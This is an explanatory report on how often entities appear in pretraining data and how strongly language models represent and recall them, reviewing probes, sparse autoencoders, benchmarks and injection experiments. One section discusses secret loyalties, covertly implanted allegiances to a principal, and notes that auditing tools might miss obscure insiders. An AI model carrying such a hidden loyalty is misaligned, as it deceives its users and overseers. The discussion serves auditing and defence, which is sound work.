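# How Often a Name Appears in Training Data and How Strongly a Language Model Represents It

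## Named entities, training data and what a strong representation means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a passage. It learns facts from its pretraining corpus, the web pages, books and other text on which developers first train it, so the facts it learns about a person or place depend on what that text contains. An entity is a particular named thing, such as a person, company, state or film. Models answer questions about famous entities much more accurately than questions about obscure ones, and *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) linked this gap to the number of pretraining documents that mention the entities in a question and its answer.

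The long tail is the very large set of entities that each appear only a few times in the corpus. It includes most people whose names are online. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's answers about a small town or a minor official. It also matters to people who audit models for hidden allegiances, because the beneficiary could be someone few documents mention.

### How a model learns from text

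Before a model processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed list. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take four or five. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this fragmentation as a handicap in itself, since the model has to assemble a rare name from parts that also occur in many unrelated words.

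Pretraining repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model receives a stretch of real text and, at every position, outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, if the text reads "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso" and the model gives the correct token after "of" a probability of 1%, the loss there is about 4.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. The program then adjusts each of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

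Training adjusts a model's weights in the same way for a statement about Burkina Faso as for a remark about the weather, and no step marks a sentence as a fact worth keeping. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models develop their own strategies during training, which their developers mostly do not understand. Researchers therefore have to examine a finished model to find out what it has stored and where.

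Each mention of an entity in training can slightly change the model's weights, and Badhe and colleagues note in their survey that the expected update from a fact is proportional to that fact's share of the corpus. Updates from a rare fact are few and far apart, and updates from other text can undo them in between. The model can also lower its loss by learning a general pattern, which takes less storage than individual facts. In the survey's example, a model can predict that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant, which will often be right and doesn't require storing anything about that person.

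### Hidden states, directions and probes

A model processes tokens in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that runs to thousands in a large model. The initial list depends only on the token itself. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens, so by the middle of the stack the hidden state at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" differs a good deal from the one in "the river Jordan". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced the process in Gemma 2, a family of openly available models from Google. Early layers combine information from a name's tokens at the last one, and later components extract the relevant attribute from there and move it to the position where the model produces its answer. Researchers who want to see what a model represents about someone therefore usually look at the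 last token of the name.

Researchers typically look for a direction, a fixed pattern in hidden states along which the model encodes some property. For example, if a toy hidden state is (3, 1, −2) and the direction for "this is a person" is (1, 0, −1), multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 5. For a city with the hidden state (−1, 2, 2), the same sum is −3. If high sums reliably go with people and low sums with everything else, the direction encodes personhood. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent meaningful properties in this way, and much of the evidence about entities relies on it.

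One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. A researcher collects hidden states for, say, a thousand names, labels each name as living or dead, fits the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. Success on the held-out names shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it when it writes an answer. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running and checking whether its output changes accordingly.

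A model has many more things and properties to encode than it has numbers in a hidden state. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them as directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A hidden state with thousands of numbers has room for a huge number of such directions, but they overlap slightly, so a reading along one direction picks up faint traces of others.

Probes find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find representations that nobody specified in advance. An SAE is a small second network trained on many hidden states from the model under study. It learns a large dictionary of items, called latents, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the text that activates it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained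 three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and others responded to famous people, countries and cities.

### How uneven the mentions are

Badhe and colleagues describe the information in web text as following, roughly, a power law: a few items occur constantly and most occur hardly at all. In the simplest version, the count of an entity is inversely proportional to its rank,

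$$\text{mentions}(r) = \frac{C}{r},$$

where *r* is the entity's place in the order of frequency and *C* is the count of the most frequent one. Let *C* be 20 million, and let there be a million entities in all.

| Rank | Mentions | Share of all mentions held by entities down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 84% |
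| 1,000,000 | 20 | 100% |

The 1,000 most frequent entities, 0.1% of the total, account for more than half of all mentions, while the 500,000 least frequent account for about 5%. A bigger corpus of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because doubling the text only doubles every count. The millionth entity would go from 20 mentions to 40, and the corpus would have to grow a thousandfold for it to reach the 20,000 mentions that the thousandth entity had originally.

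The figures depend heavily on how steep the law is. If counts fell with rank to the power 0.8, the millionth entity would have about 317 mentions, and with the power 1.2 it would have about one. Real corpora don't follow such a curve exactly, but their counts are also lopsided. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn about entities from their pretraining data, sorts Wikipedia's entities into head, torso and tail by how often hyperlinks point to them, and reports that torso and tail together make up 99.7% of the total. Most people and organizations have no Wikipedia article at all, because they wouldn't meet its standard of notability.

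Some of the millionth entity's 20 mentions will give a model little to learn from, because they are only a byline or a name in a list of attendees. A model can learn that a person works for a certain ministry only from text that connects the two, so researchers also use the co-occurrence count, which is the number of documents or training sequences in which two entities appear together. This count can't exceed the number of documents or sequences that mention the rarer entity. If one in ten of the millionth entity's mentions also names her employer, the model has two chances to learn the connection.

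### Five meanings of "strongly represented"

Saying that a language model represents the president of France strongly and a deputy mayor in Limoges weakly can mean at least five things. Each is measured differently, and an entity may score high on one measure and low on another.

The most familiar sense of a strong representation is correct recall of facts. The usual measure is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without supplied text or search. Recall comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got every one wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that this rule mislabels some entities, since a model can guess correctly about an entity it has no information on, or miss the particular questions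 asked about one it does have information on.

A model may also have a familiarity signal, internal activity that marks a name as known or unknown before the model uses any particular fact about it. In Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that is active on names such as "Michael Jordan" and another that is active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same two latents also distinguish known from unknown films, cities and songs. This signal applies to the name as a whole and contains no information about who the person is.

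Distinctness is how far an entity's hidden state lies from those of similar entities. Two junior ministers with similar surnames and careers may produce hidden states that almost coincide, and the model will then tend to attribute one's biography to the other. Rarity plausibly makes this worse. Badhe and colleagues report theoretical work in which superposition harms rare items most, because training gives them representations that overlap heavily with others. This result concerns idealized models, so it gives a reason to expect crowding among rare names in a real model but doesn't measure how much there is.

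Then there is the question of whether a simple formula can read an entity's attributes from its hidden state. A linear relational embedding (LRE) is a linear map that takes the hidden state of an entity to its attribute, for example from a country to its capital:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b},$$

where **s** is the hidden state of the country, **o** is the hidden state from which the model would produce the capital's name, and the matrix *W* and the offset **b** are the same for every country. When one map works for France, Peru and Burkina Faso alike, the model stores the relation in an orderly form that an outside observer can read. A model could still give the right capital for a country on which the map fails, by some less regular route.

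Finally, an entity may have its own latent in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, one that is active on that entity and little else. This form of strength is the most convenient for a person inspecting the model, because the entity appears as a labeled item in a list, but it also depends the most on the tool used to measure it, the autoencoder. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. If an entity has no latent, the model may have no clear representation of it, or the dictionary may have failed to capture one.

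A language model can treat a name as familiar even when it has no facts to recall about the person. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up, and it declined to answer. When they artificially introduced signals of familiarity into the model, it began to hallucinate, stating invented details as fact. The intervention changed only whether the model treated the name as one it could answer questions about.

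### Secret loyalties and their principals

Auditors are interested in this because a model might have a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has one when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests, and operators, auditors and users do not learn of this in normal use. The actor, called the principal, may be a state, a company, an executive at an AI developer or anyone else with the means to tamper with a model. The loyalty must be both intentional and concealed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes secret loyalties from overt ones, such as a directive in a developer's published specification, which public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some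 politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended, and if that is right, the case resembles a secret loyalty but is not one.

An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty has an advantage over one looking for an arbitrary hidden trigger, which could be any string of characters. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model must in some form represent its principal distinctly from other actors, and that the list of plausible principals is finite, so an auditor can write it out and test each name. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones if every technical insider with access to training infrastructure is included.

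The names in those two groups probably appear in training data at very different rates. The corpus contains a great deal about the 25, while many of the insiders may be engineers with a handful of papers and a conference biography. Insiders are also well placed to carry out the attack because, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), they have direct access to training infrastructure and data, which an outside group would first have to obtain. If an auditor's tools detect only entities that a model represents strongly, the search could cover the heads of state and miss the engineers.

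How serious that gap would be depends on which kind of strength a loyalty requires. Even if a loyal model must represent its principal distinctly, it need not be able to recite the principal's biography, and a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text need not have a latent for the name. Installing the loyalty may also change the starting point, since the training data would ordinarily have to identify the principal and present their interests favorably, which would add mentions of a name that barely appeared in the pretraining corpus.

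## Factual accuracy as entities get rarer

To show that a model does worse on rare entities, researchers need to know how often each entity appears in the training text. Counting is difficult because a pretraining corpus runs to terabytes, one person may appear under several names, and several people may share one name. Most developers also keep their corpora private. Some researchers therefore count names in a public corpus, while others use a measure of fame instead, such as how many people read an entity's Wikipedia article.

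### Counting names in a corpus

Entity linking is the most careful method. A program matches the names in each document to entries in a reference database such as Wikidata, a public collection of facts about entities. If it works, it matches "Jordan" to the country in one document and to the basketball player in another. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker over 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They also ran it on sets of trivia questions and answers. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its main entity and the answer's main entity, and called those documents relevant. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

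A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 random questions. In 33% of them the document contained enough information to answer the question, and in another 27% it contained some related information. A question with ten relevant documents therefore probably has only three or four that state the answer. The check doesn't cover documents that state the answer but that the linker missed. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question with no relevant documents, assuming the linker had made a mistake, so their results leave out facts that never appear in the corpus.

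String matching is simpler, because the program only searches for the exact characters of a name. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus that the research institute Ai2 published alongside its OLMo models. For each entity, they added up the matches for every name listed in a subset of Wikidata. An ordinary text search took 20 hours for 100 entities, so they built a compressed index that cut this to 20 minutes. About two-thirds of the entities had fewer than 1,000 matches, and about 5% had more than 100,000. *LUMOS* (2026) also uses exact matching across all the pretraining text of OLMo 2, and draws its rare entities from those that appear exactly once.

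String matching can't distinguish between entities that share a name. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge* that Wikidata has separate entries called "Jesus" for a 1979 film, a 1999 television film and the central figure of Christianity. A search for the name would count every mention of the religious figure toward both films. Such errors mostly make obscure entities look common. An engineer with an ordinary name could seem well documented when nearly all the matches refer to other people.

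### Substitutes for counting

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, ranked entities by their monthly Wikipedia page views. They wanted to test GPT-3, whose training corpus OpenAI has not released, and page views are easy to collect. But a model learns from what people write about an entity, and page views measure only how many people look it up.

Other researchers count an entity's links in Wikidata. Kumar and colleagues count the facts that have the entity as their subject, and acknowledge that any cutoff for rarity is arbitrary. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses votes or views where available, and otherwise the number of facts or works listed for the entity. For scientific papers, *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) uses citation counts, which correlate with Google hits and with how often a paper's title appears in a large searchable corpus.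 In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate an entity's frequency when only the developer can see the corpus. They found that systems relying only on a model's own knowledge struggle to classify entities that this method estimates to be rare.

These substitutes can be poor. He and colleagues counted the same entities in Dolma and in Wikidata and found a Pearson correlation of only 0.291 between the logarithms of the counts, and a rank correlation of 0.255. On the log scale, the Wikidata count explains about 8% of the variation in the Dolma count. String-matching errors may cause some of the mismatch, but probably not all of it. By contrast, Kandpal and colleagues found that their five corpora agreed closely on which trivia questions had many relevant documents, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. For trivia facts, one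 large web corpus is therefore a good substitute for another.

The studies also disagree about what counts as rare.

| Study | What it counts | Which entities are rare |
|---|---|---|
| *LUMOS* | exact matches in OLMo 2's pretraining text | those with one match |
| He and colleagues | matches of any listed name in Dolma | those with up to 1,000 matches, in the lowest of three bands |
| Kumar and colleagues | facts about the entity in Wikidata | those with fewer than 3, in the stricter of two sets |
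| Sun and colleagues | votes or views, otherwise listed facts or works | the least popular entities, which together hold a third of all popularity |

An entity with 900 matches in Dolma counts as rare under one of these definitions but is a thousand times too common for another. Readers therefore can't directly compare percentages for "tail entities" from different studies, but they can compare the direction of the effect.

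### Accuracy and relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced. The largest was BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. They gave each model four sample questions with answers, then a new question with no supporting text. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. The pattern was similar in other model families and on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. Larger models did better overall, but their accuracy also depended on document counts.

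The number of documents that mention the question's entity alone also predicts accuracy, as does the number that mention the answer alone. But among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that neither count correlated with accuracy.

Famous entities tend to appear together with many other entities, so across all questions, a high count for one name usually comes with a high count for the pair of names. This makes the single count look informative. The link does not hold among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents. Some of these questions are about famous people, but the corpus hardly ever mentions the fact being asked about. A film star's name may appear in the training data a million times and the name of her primary school twice, and her fame does little to help the model name the school.

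Facts, as well as entities, can therefore be rare. A little-known person has few well-documented facts, but a famous person also has many facts that the corpus barely mentions. The evidence is weaker for rare facts, though. If only a third of relevant documents state the answer, a question with three relevant documents has about one that states it, and some questions have none.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare entities are also harder for people, using the human raters who had answered the Natural Questions. Five raters had labeled each question, so the researchers scored one rater against the other four. The raters were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare entities are more often simple factual ones, and that the Wikipedia articles about them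 are shorter and easier to search.

The raters had the Wikipedia article in front of them, while the models answered from memory. The comparison shows that the questions about rare entities are clear and answerable. It can't show that facts about rare entities would be as easy to remember as facts about common ones if the corpus mentioned both equally often.

### Removing documents and training again

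A correlation between the number of relevant documents and accuracy could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each band. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model from scratch on what was left.

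The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Since Kandpal and colleagues had chosen which documents to remove, this is good evidence that models answer common questions correctly because the corpus contains documents about them. The second model also received 30% less training, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues dealt with this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training would reduce accuracy on those questions too. A comparison with questions whose documents were not deleted would have separated the two effects. Still, a slight general weakening is unlikely to explain a large drop.

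On questions with few relevant documents, both models did badly and the difference between them was small. This doesn't show that documents matter less for rare facts, because accuracy had little room to fall. If the first model answered 5 of the 100 questions in a band correctly, deleting documents could lower its accuracy by at most 5 points, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. An experiment on rare facts would have to add documents and test whether accuracy rises. The retraining result supports a causal link for facts that models know, but it doesn't measure the effect of a few extra mentions of an obscure person.

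### The popularity curve and its distortions

Most trivia datasets focus on well-known things. TriviaQA's questions typically have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so few of them are about rare entities. Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to include more of these entities. They randomly sampled facts from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as a person's occupation and a film's director, and used fixed templates to turn them into 14,000 questions. They then tested ten models on the questions and recorded the page views of the entity in each question.

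GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, its strongest version, davinci-003, scored 19%, and much smaller models scored 15% and 16%. For almost every relation, accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and about 0.1 for the smallest model of another family. A weak model's accuracy varies little with popularity because it answers few questions about famous entities correctly either.

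Even the 19% probably overstates what GPT-3 had stored, because the model could have guessed some answers. People's names often suggest their nationality, and for relations with few possible answers, models tend to give the most common one, such as red for a color. Mallen and colleagues found that accuracy for the country relation was high at every level of popularity. For directors, who can rarely be guessed from a film's title, accuracy climbed steadily with page views. Asking a model who preceded an obscure official would be a better test of whether it has stored anything about her than asking what country she is from.

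Strict marking, by contrast, makes scores too low. Kumar and colleagues tested davinci-003 on questions that GPT-3 had written from Wikidata facts. It scored 26.5% on entities with 15 to 100 facts and 22.1% on entities with fewer than 3. They then read 100 of the answers marked wrong in the rarer set, and only 45 were plainly wrong. Another 19 were too broad or too narrow, such as South Korea when the expected answer was Seoul, 9 were right but worded differently, and 3 were one of several right answers. Accepting these three kinds of answer would raise the score from 22% to about 46%. The sample is small and the 19 answers that were too broad or too narrow are debatable, but it shows that low accuracy on rare entities can partly reflect poor questions and marking.

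### Head, torso and tail

Sun and colleagues built a larger test and also measured how often models declined to answer. They ranked entities by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The head held a few very popular entities, the torso held a larger middle group and the tail held the rest. On the film site IMDb, where they measured popularity by votes, the head had 767 titles and the tail had more than 7.5 million. They wrote about 18,000 questions on films, books, academics and general knowledge, split equally among the three groups, and told the models to reply "unsure" when they lacked confidence. ChatGPT marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 98% of a sample of 840.

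| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4, wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4, no answer | 36.4% | 46.9% | 65.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no answer | 53.5% | 53.8% | 55.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by domain. It answered 59% of questions about head films correctly, 55% about torso films and only 11% about tail films. Its accuracy on books changed much less from head to tail (23%, 24% and 17%), and on academics it scored only 16% even for the head. Sun and colleagues favor the explanation that the most popular scholars get far less coverage than popular films. Fame within a field may therefore matter less than the amount of text about the field as a whole.

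They also tested whether models do worse on unusual kinds of fact, such as a college's sister college, than on common kinds. GPT-4 did worse, scoring 43% on the common kinds and 37% on the rest. But ChatGPT did slightly better on the unusual kinds, and several other models showed little difference. The popularity of the entity had a much more consistent effect.

### Results on current models

These benchmarks tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models are much more accurate overall, but their accuracy still falls as entities get rarer.

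*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) asked models to write at length about rivers, natural disasters and cars, and scored the factual accuracy of the text. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on popular entities, depending on the domain, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. A much weaker Llama model scored lower on popular entities than GPT-5 did on rare ones. Its scores fell from 0.39 on popular rivers to 0.15 on rare ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but were about the same on popular and rare cars, at 0.33 and 0.35.

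Popularity matters less in *Beyond Questions* (2026), which sorted entities by their number of statements in Wikidata and took 200 from each of three groups. It measured precision, the share of a model's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that the model produces. From the least to the most popular group, the precision of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, rose from 0.37 to 0.48 and its recall from 0.35 to 0.47. The recall of Meta's Llama 4 Scout was about 0.09 in all three groups, similar to the flat results of the small models in PopQA. DeepSeek's scores may have risen only modestly partly because the number of Wikidata statements is a poor guide to how often a name appears in a corpus.

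*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that the best models now know almost all facts, even rare ones. Its 1,094 questions cover facts on which two web documents disagreed, and all the documents were ones that a standard quality filter would have thrown away. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed to give any verified answer to 2% to 3% of these questions, compared with 25% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 81% for a model with two billion parameters.

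But these questions concern little-known documents more than little-known entities. One of them asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as August 26, 1910 and others as August 27. Pan and colleagues also kept a question only if authoritative public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers, which rules out most people without an article. Their results show that current models have stored many minor facts from public reference works, but not whether they have stored anything about an engineer with three papers and a conference biography.

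The study also counts the documents supporting each side of a disagreement. Models were more likely to recall the fact at all when more documents supported the common answer, and more likely to recall both answers when more documents supported the less common one. Even Kimi K3, the best performer, gave both answers on only 52% of questions. Models often recall the version of a fact that the corpus repeats most and omit the other, even when they have plenty of information about the person.

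### Declining, inventing and choosing the famous name

When a model can't recall a fact, it may decline to answer or make something up, and developers can influence which it does. In the Head-to-Tail results, GPT-4 left 65% of tail questions unanswered, so it gave fewer wrong answers about rare entities than about popular ones. Llama 2 declined about equally often in all three groups, so it gave more wrong answers as entities got rarer. Of the tail questions it tried to answer, it got 86% wrong. LLaMA 33B, an older model, got 80% of all questions wrong and hardly ever declined. Sun and colleagues suspect that training after pretraining accounts for the difference. A low error rate on obscure people may therefore mean that a model is cautious rather than well informed.

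Models invent details more often as entities get rarer. *Dreaming Up Authors* found that models asked who wrote a scientific paper invent authors less often when the paper has more citations, across the models and disciplines it tested. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models respond to questions about nonexistent concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones. This makes invented concepts useful for testing, because any detail a model gives about one is certain to be false, whereas checking a claim about a rare concept may take hours. The similarity also suggests that a model treats a name that appeared a few times in its training data much like one that never appeared.

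Some wrong answers come from a better-known name or association. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. For a man who had worked on visual effects for the film *John Carter*, it gave the profession as actor, the usual guess for a name in film credits. It gave the source of computer scientist Josef Kittler's PhD as the University of Surrey, where he was a professor, instead of Cambridge. In each case the wrong answer appears much more often than the right one near the words in the question. When a model gives a lot of detail about an obscure person, an auditor should check whether it is describing a better-known person with a similar name.

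Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied this tendency to choose the more familiar name in a simpler setting. They asked models questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about fifteen times larger, but their training corpus mentions France about three times as often. A model that hasn't learned the areas can still do better than chance by choosing the country it has seen more often, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62).

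Chan and colleagues studied how models choose the larger of two entities by predicting a model's answers from three factors: which entity it had seen more often so far in training, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. They measured each factor's importance by how much worse the predictions became without it. In models they trained themselves, with only 163 million parameters, frequency was the best predictor at first. Its importance peaked after about 200 training steps and had faded by step 1,000. The models then tended to favor whichever entity came first or last in the question. They began answering by size later, and only if the training data contained enough sentences comparing entities by size. They never learned the task when such sentences made up 0.01% of the data or were absent.

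Chan and colleagues then selected training passages so that every entity received roughly the same number of mentions. The early phase of choosing by frequency almost vanished, and the models learned to answer correctly sooner. Of the rarity experiments described here, this one comes closest to filling the gap left by the retraining test, because it changes how mentions are distributed and measures the effect. But selecting passages by entity also changes their subject matter. Evening out the counts might mean discarding political reporting about the United States and keeping articles about fruit in Madagascar, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for this.

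The same order appeared in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 trained on ordinary text. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, after about 9 billion tokens, frequency best predicted its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included 8 of the 9 versions that asked for the smaller item, where choosing the better-known name is usually wrong. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while those with 13 and 32 billion did. In the small models that did learn the task, accuracy stayed somewhat higher when the right answer was also the more familiar name, even late in training.

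The study provides little evidence about people whom almost no document mentions. Even Luxembourg, one of its less frequent countries, appears 6.8 million times in the OLMo 2 corpus. The results therefore concern a model's preference for the more common of two well-known names. That preference may be stronger or different when one name is almost unknown.

### Facts known from one side

Models can also accept a fact stated in one direction and reject it in the other. In a test by He and colleagues, OLMo 2 13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but rejected the statement that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. The statements are equivalent, but the rejected one starts with the obscure name instead of the famous one.

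He and colleagues tested this on four relations that work the same way in both directions: being siblings, being married, sharing a border and being twinned towns. They took thousands of true facts linking an entity with more than 100,000 matches in Dolma to one with fewer, and asked the model about each fact in both directions. The model had to reply with a single word, such as "yes" or "no". They also tried up to 36 combinations of the two entities' names and counted a fact as recognized if the model said yes to any of them.

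When the lesser-known spouse had at most 1,000 matches, OLMo 2 32B recognized 71% of marriages if the question began with the famous spouse and 45% if it began with the other. When both spouses had more than 100,000 matches, it recognized 67% in either order. For siblings, the gap was 11 percentage points in the rarest group and less than 1 point when the less famous sibling had between 10,000 and 100,000 matches. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, whose developers haven't published their training data, showed the same pattern for marriages and siblings. The pattern didn't hold for shared borders, where OLMo 2 32B showed no reliable difference for the rarest places and the other two models did slightly better when the question began with the obscure place.

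He et al. conjecture that famous entities more often appear as the subject of a sentence, and in English the subject usually comes first. For example, a newspaper might write that a footballer has a brother, but it would seldom begin a sentence with the brother. Since a model learns to predict each token from those before it, it would get much more practice at predicting the obscure name from the famous one than the reverse.

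Every statement in the test was true, so the gap could also come from a model's tendency to agree with any sentence that begins with a famous name, even if it knows nothing about the marriage. Counting even a single yes among 36 attempts makes this explanation more likely. He and colleagues could have tested it by adding false statements, such as marriages between people who never met. Their counts are also approximate for OLMo 2, because Ai2 trained it on a mix of text that differs from Dolma.

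Work on newer models suggests that they often store information they can't always produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has encoded, or stored in some form, from facts it can recall directly, without reasoning first. Models encoded rare facts at a rate only about 5 percentage points lower than popular ones, but the gap in direct recall was far larger. The study also compared questions that follow the usual direction of a fact with questions that reverse it. Models handled the reversed questions well when they could choose from several options, but struggled when they had to produce the answer themselves.

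Closed-book accuracy would then understate what a current model has stored about rare entities, especially when the question starts from the obscure name. If an auditor asks a model who a junior engineer is and it refuses to answer, the auditor has learned that the model can't or won't describe her from her name alone. The model may still pick her out from a list of colleagues. The facts in this study still had to be well enough known for researchers to write and check questions about them, so it can't show how rare an entity can be before a model stores nothing about it.

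## How repeated mentions become stored facts

The minimum number of mentions a model needs to store a fact depends on how much each mention changes the model and how much of that change remains by the next mention.

### Gains and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how repeated mentions become stored facts by adding invented facts to the training of Ai2's OLMo models. Ai2 has published partly trained versions of these models together with the text used at each training step, so the researchers could resume training from them. They used models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

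At each training step, a model processes one batch of text. Chang and colleagues replaced a small part of some batches with a passage about something fictional, such as the fortieth government of Mars. GPT-4 wrote the passages, so the models could not have been trained on their contents before. In one version of the experiment, the researchers inserted the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, they inserted ten paraphrases at the same intervals, and in a third, they inserted the passage only once. Ordinary pretraining then continued until about step 2,000.

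The test used 1,800 sentences, each ending in a phrase from the invented facts, such as "Zorgon's leadership", and measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that phrase. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. The log probability rose sharply after every injection, then fell until the next one. The rise was largest for the exact sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. Part of each gain remained, so the gains accumulated over repeated mentions.

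Log probabilities show learning that a test of closed-book accuracy would miss. Suppose a model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, and each mention adds a lasting 0.5 to its log probability. The probability is about 0.27% after two mentions and about 15% after ten. The accuracy test would score the model's answer as wrong until the right answer became more probable than every wrong one.

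Chang and colleagues defined retention as the share of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last mention:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}},$$

where ℓ(*t*) is the log probability at that time, and the other two values are those before the first mention and at the peak. If the log probability was −8 before the first mention, −4 at the peak and −6 after another thousand steps, the model has retained half of the gain. Retention fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

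$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

The model therefore loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The constant *a*, which measures how fast the model forgets, ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Repeating the same passage produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, even on the paraphrased test sentences. But the model usually forgot repeated passages faster. The decay constant was lower with paraphrases in seven of nine comparisons, equal in one and higher in one. By step 2,000, the two methods had left the model with similar gains.

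The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each mention than the smaller one. A model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from a mention than one pretrained on 170 billion. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 produced larger immediate gains, but the model forgot them much faster and would have lost the whole gain dozens of times sooner.

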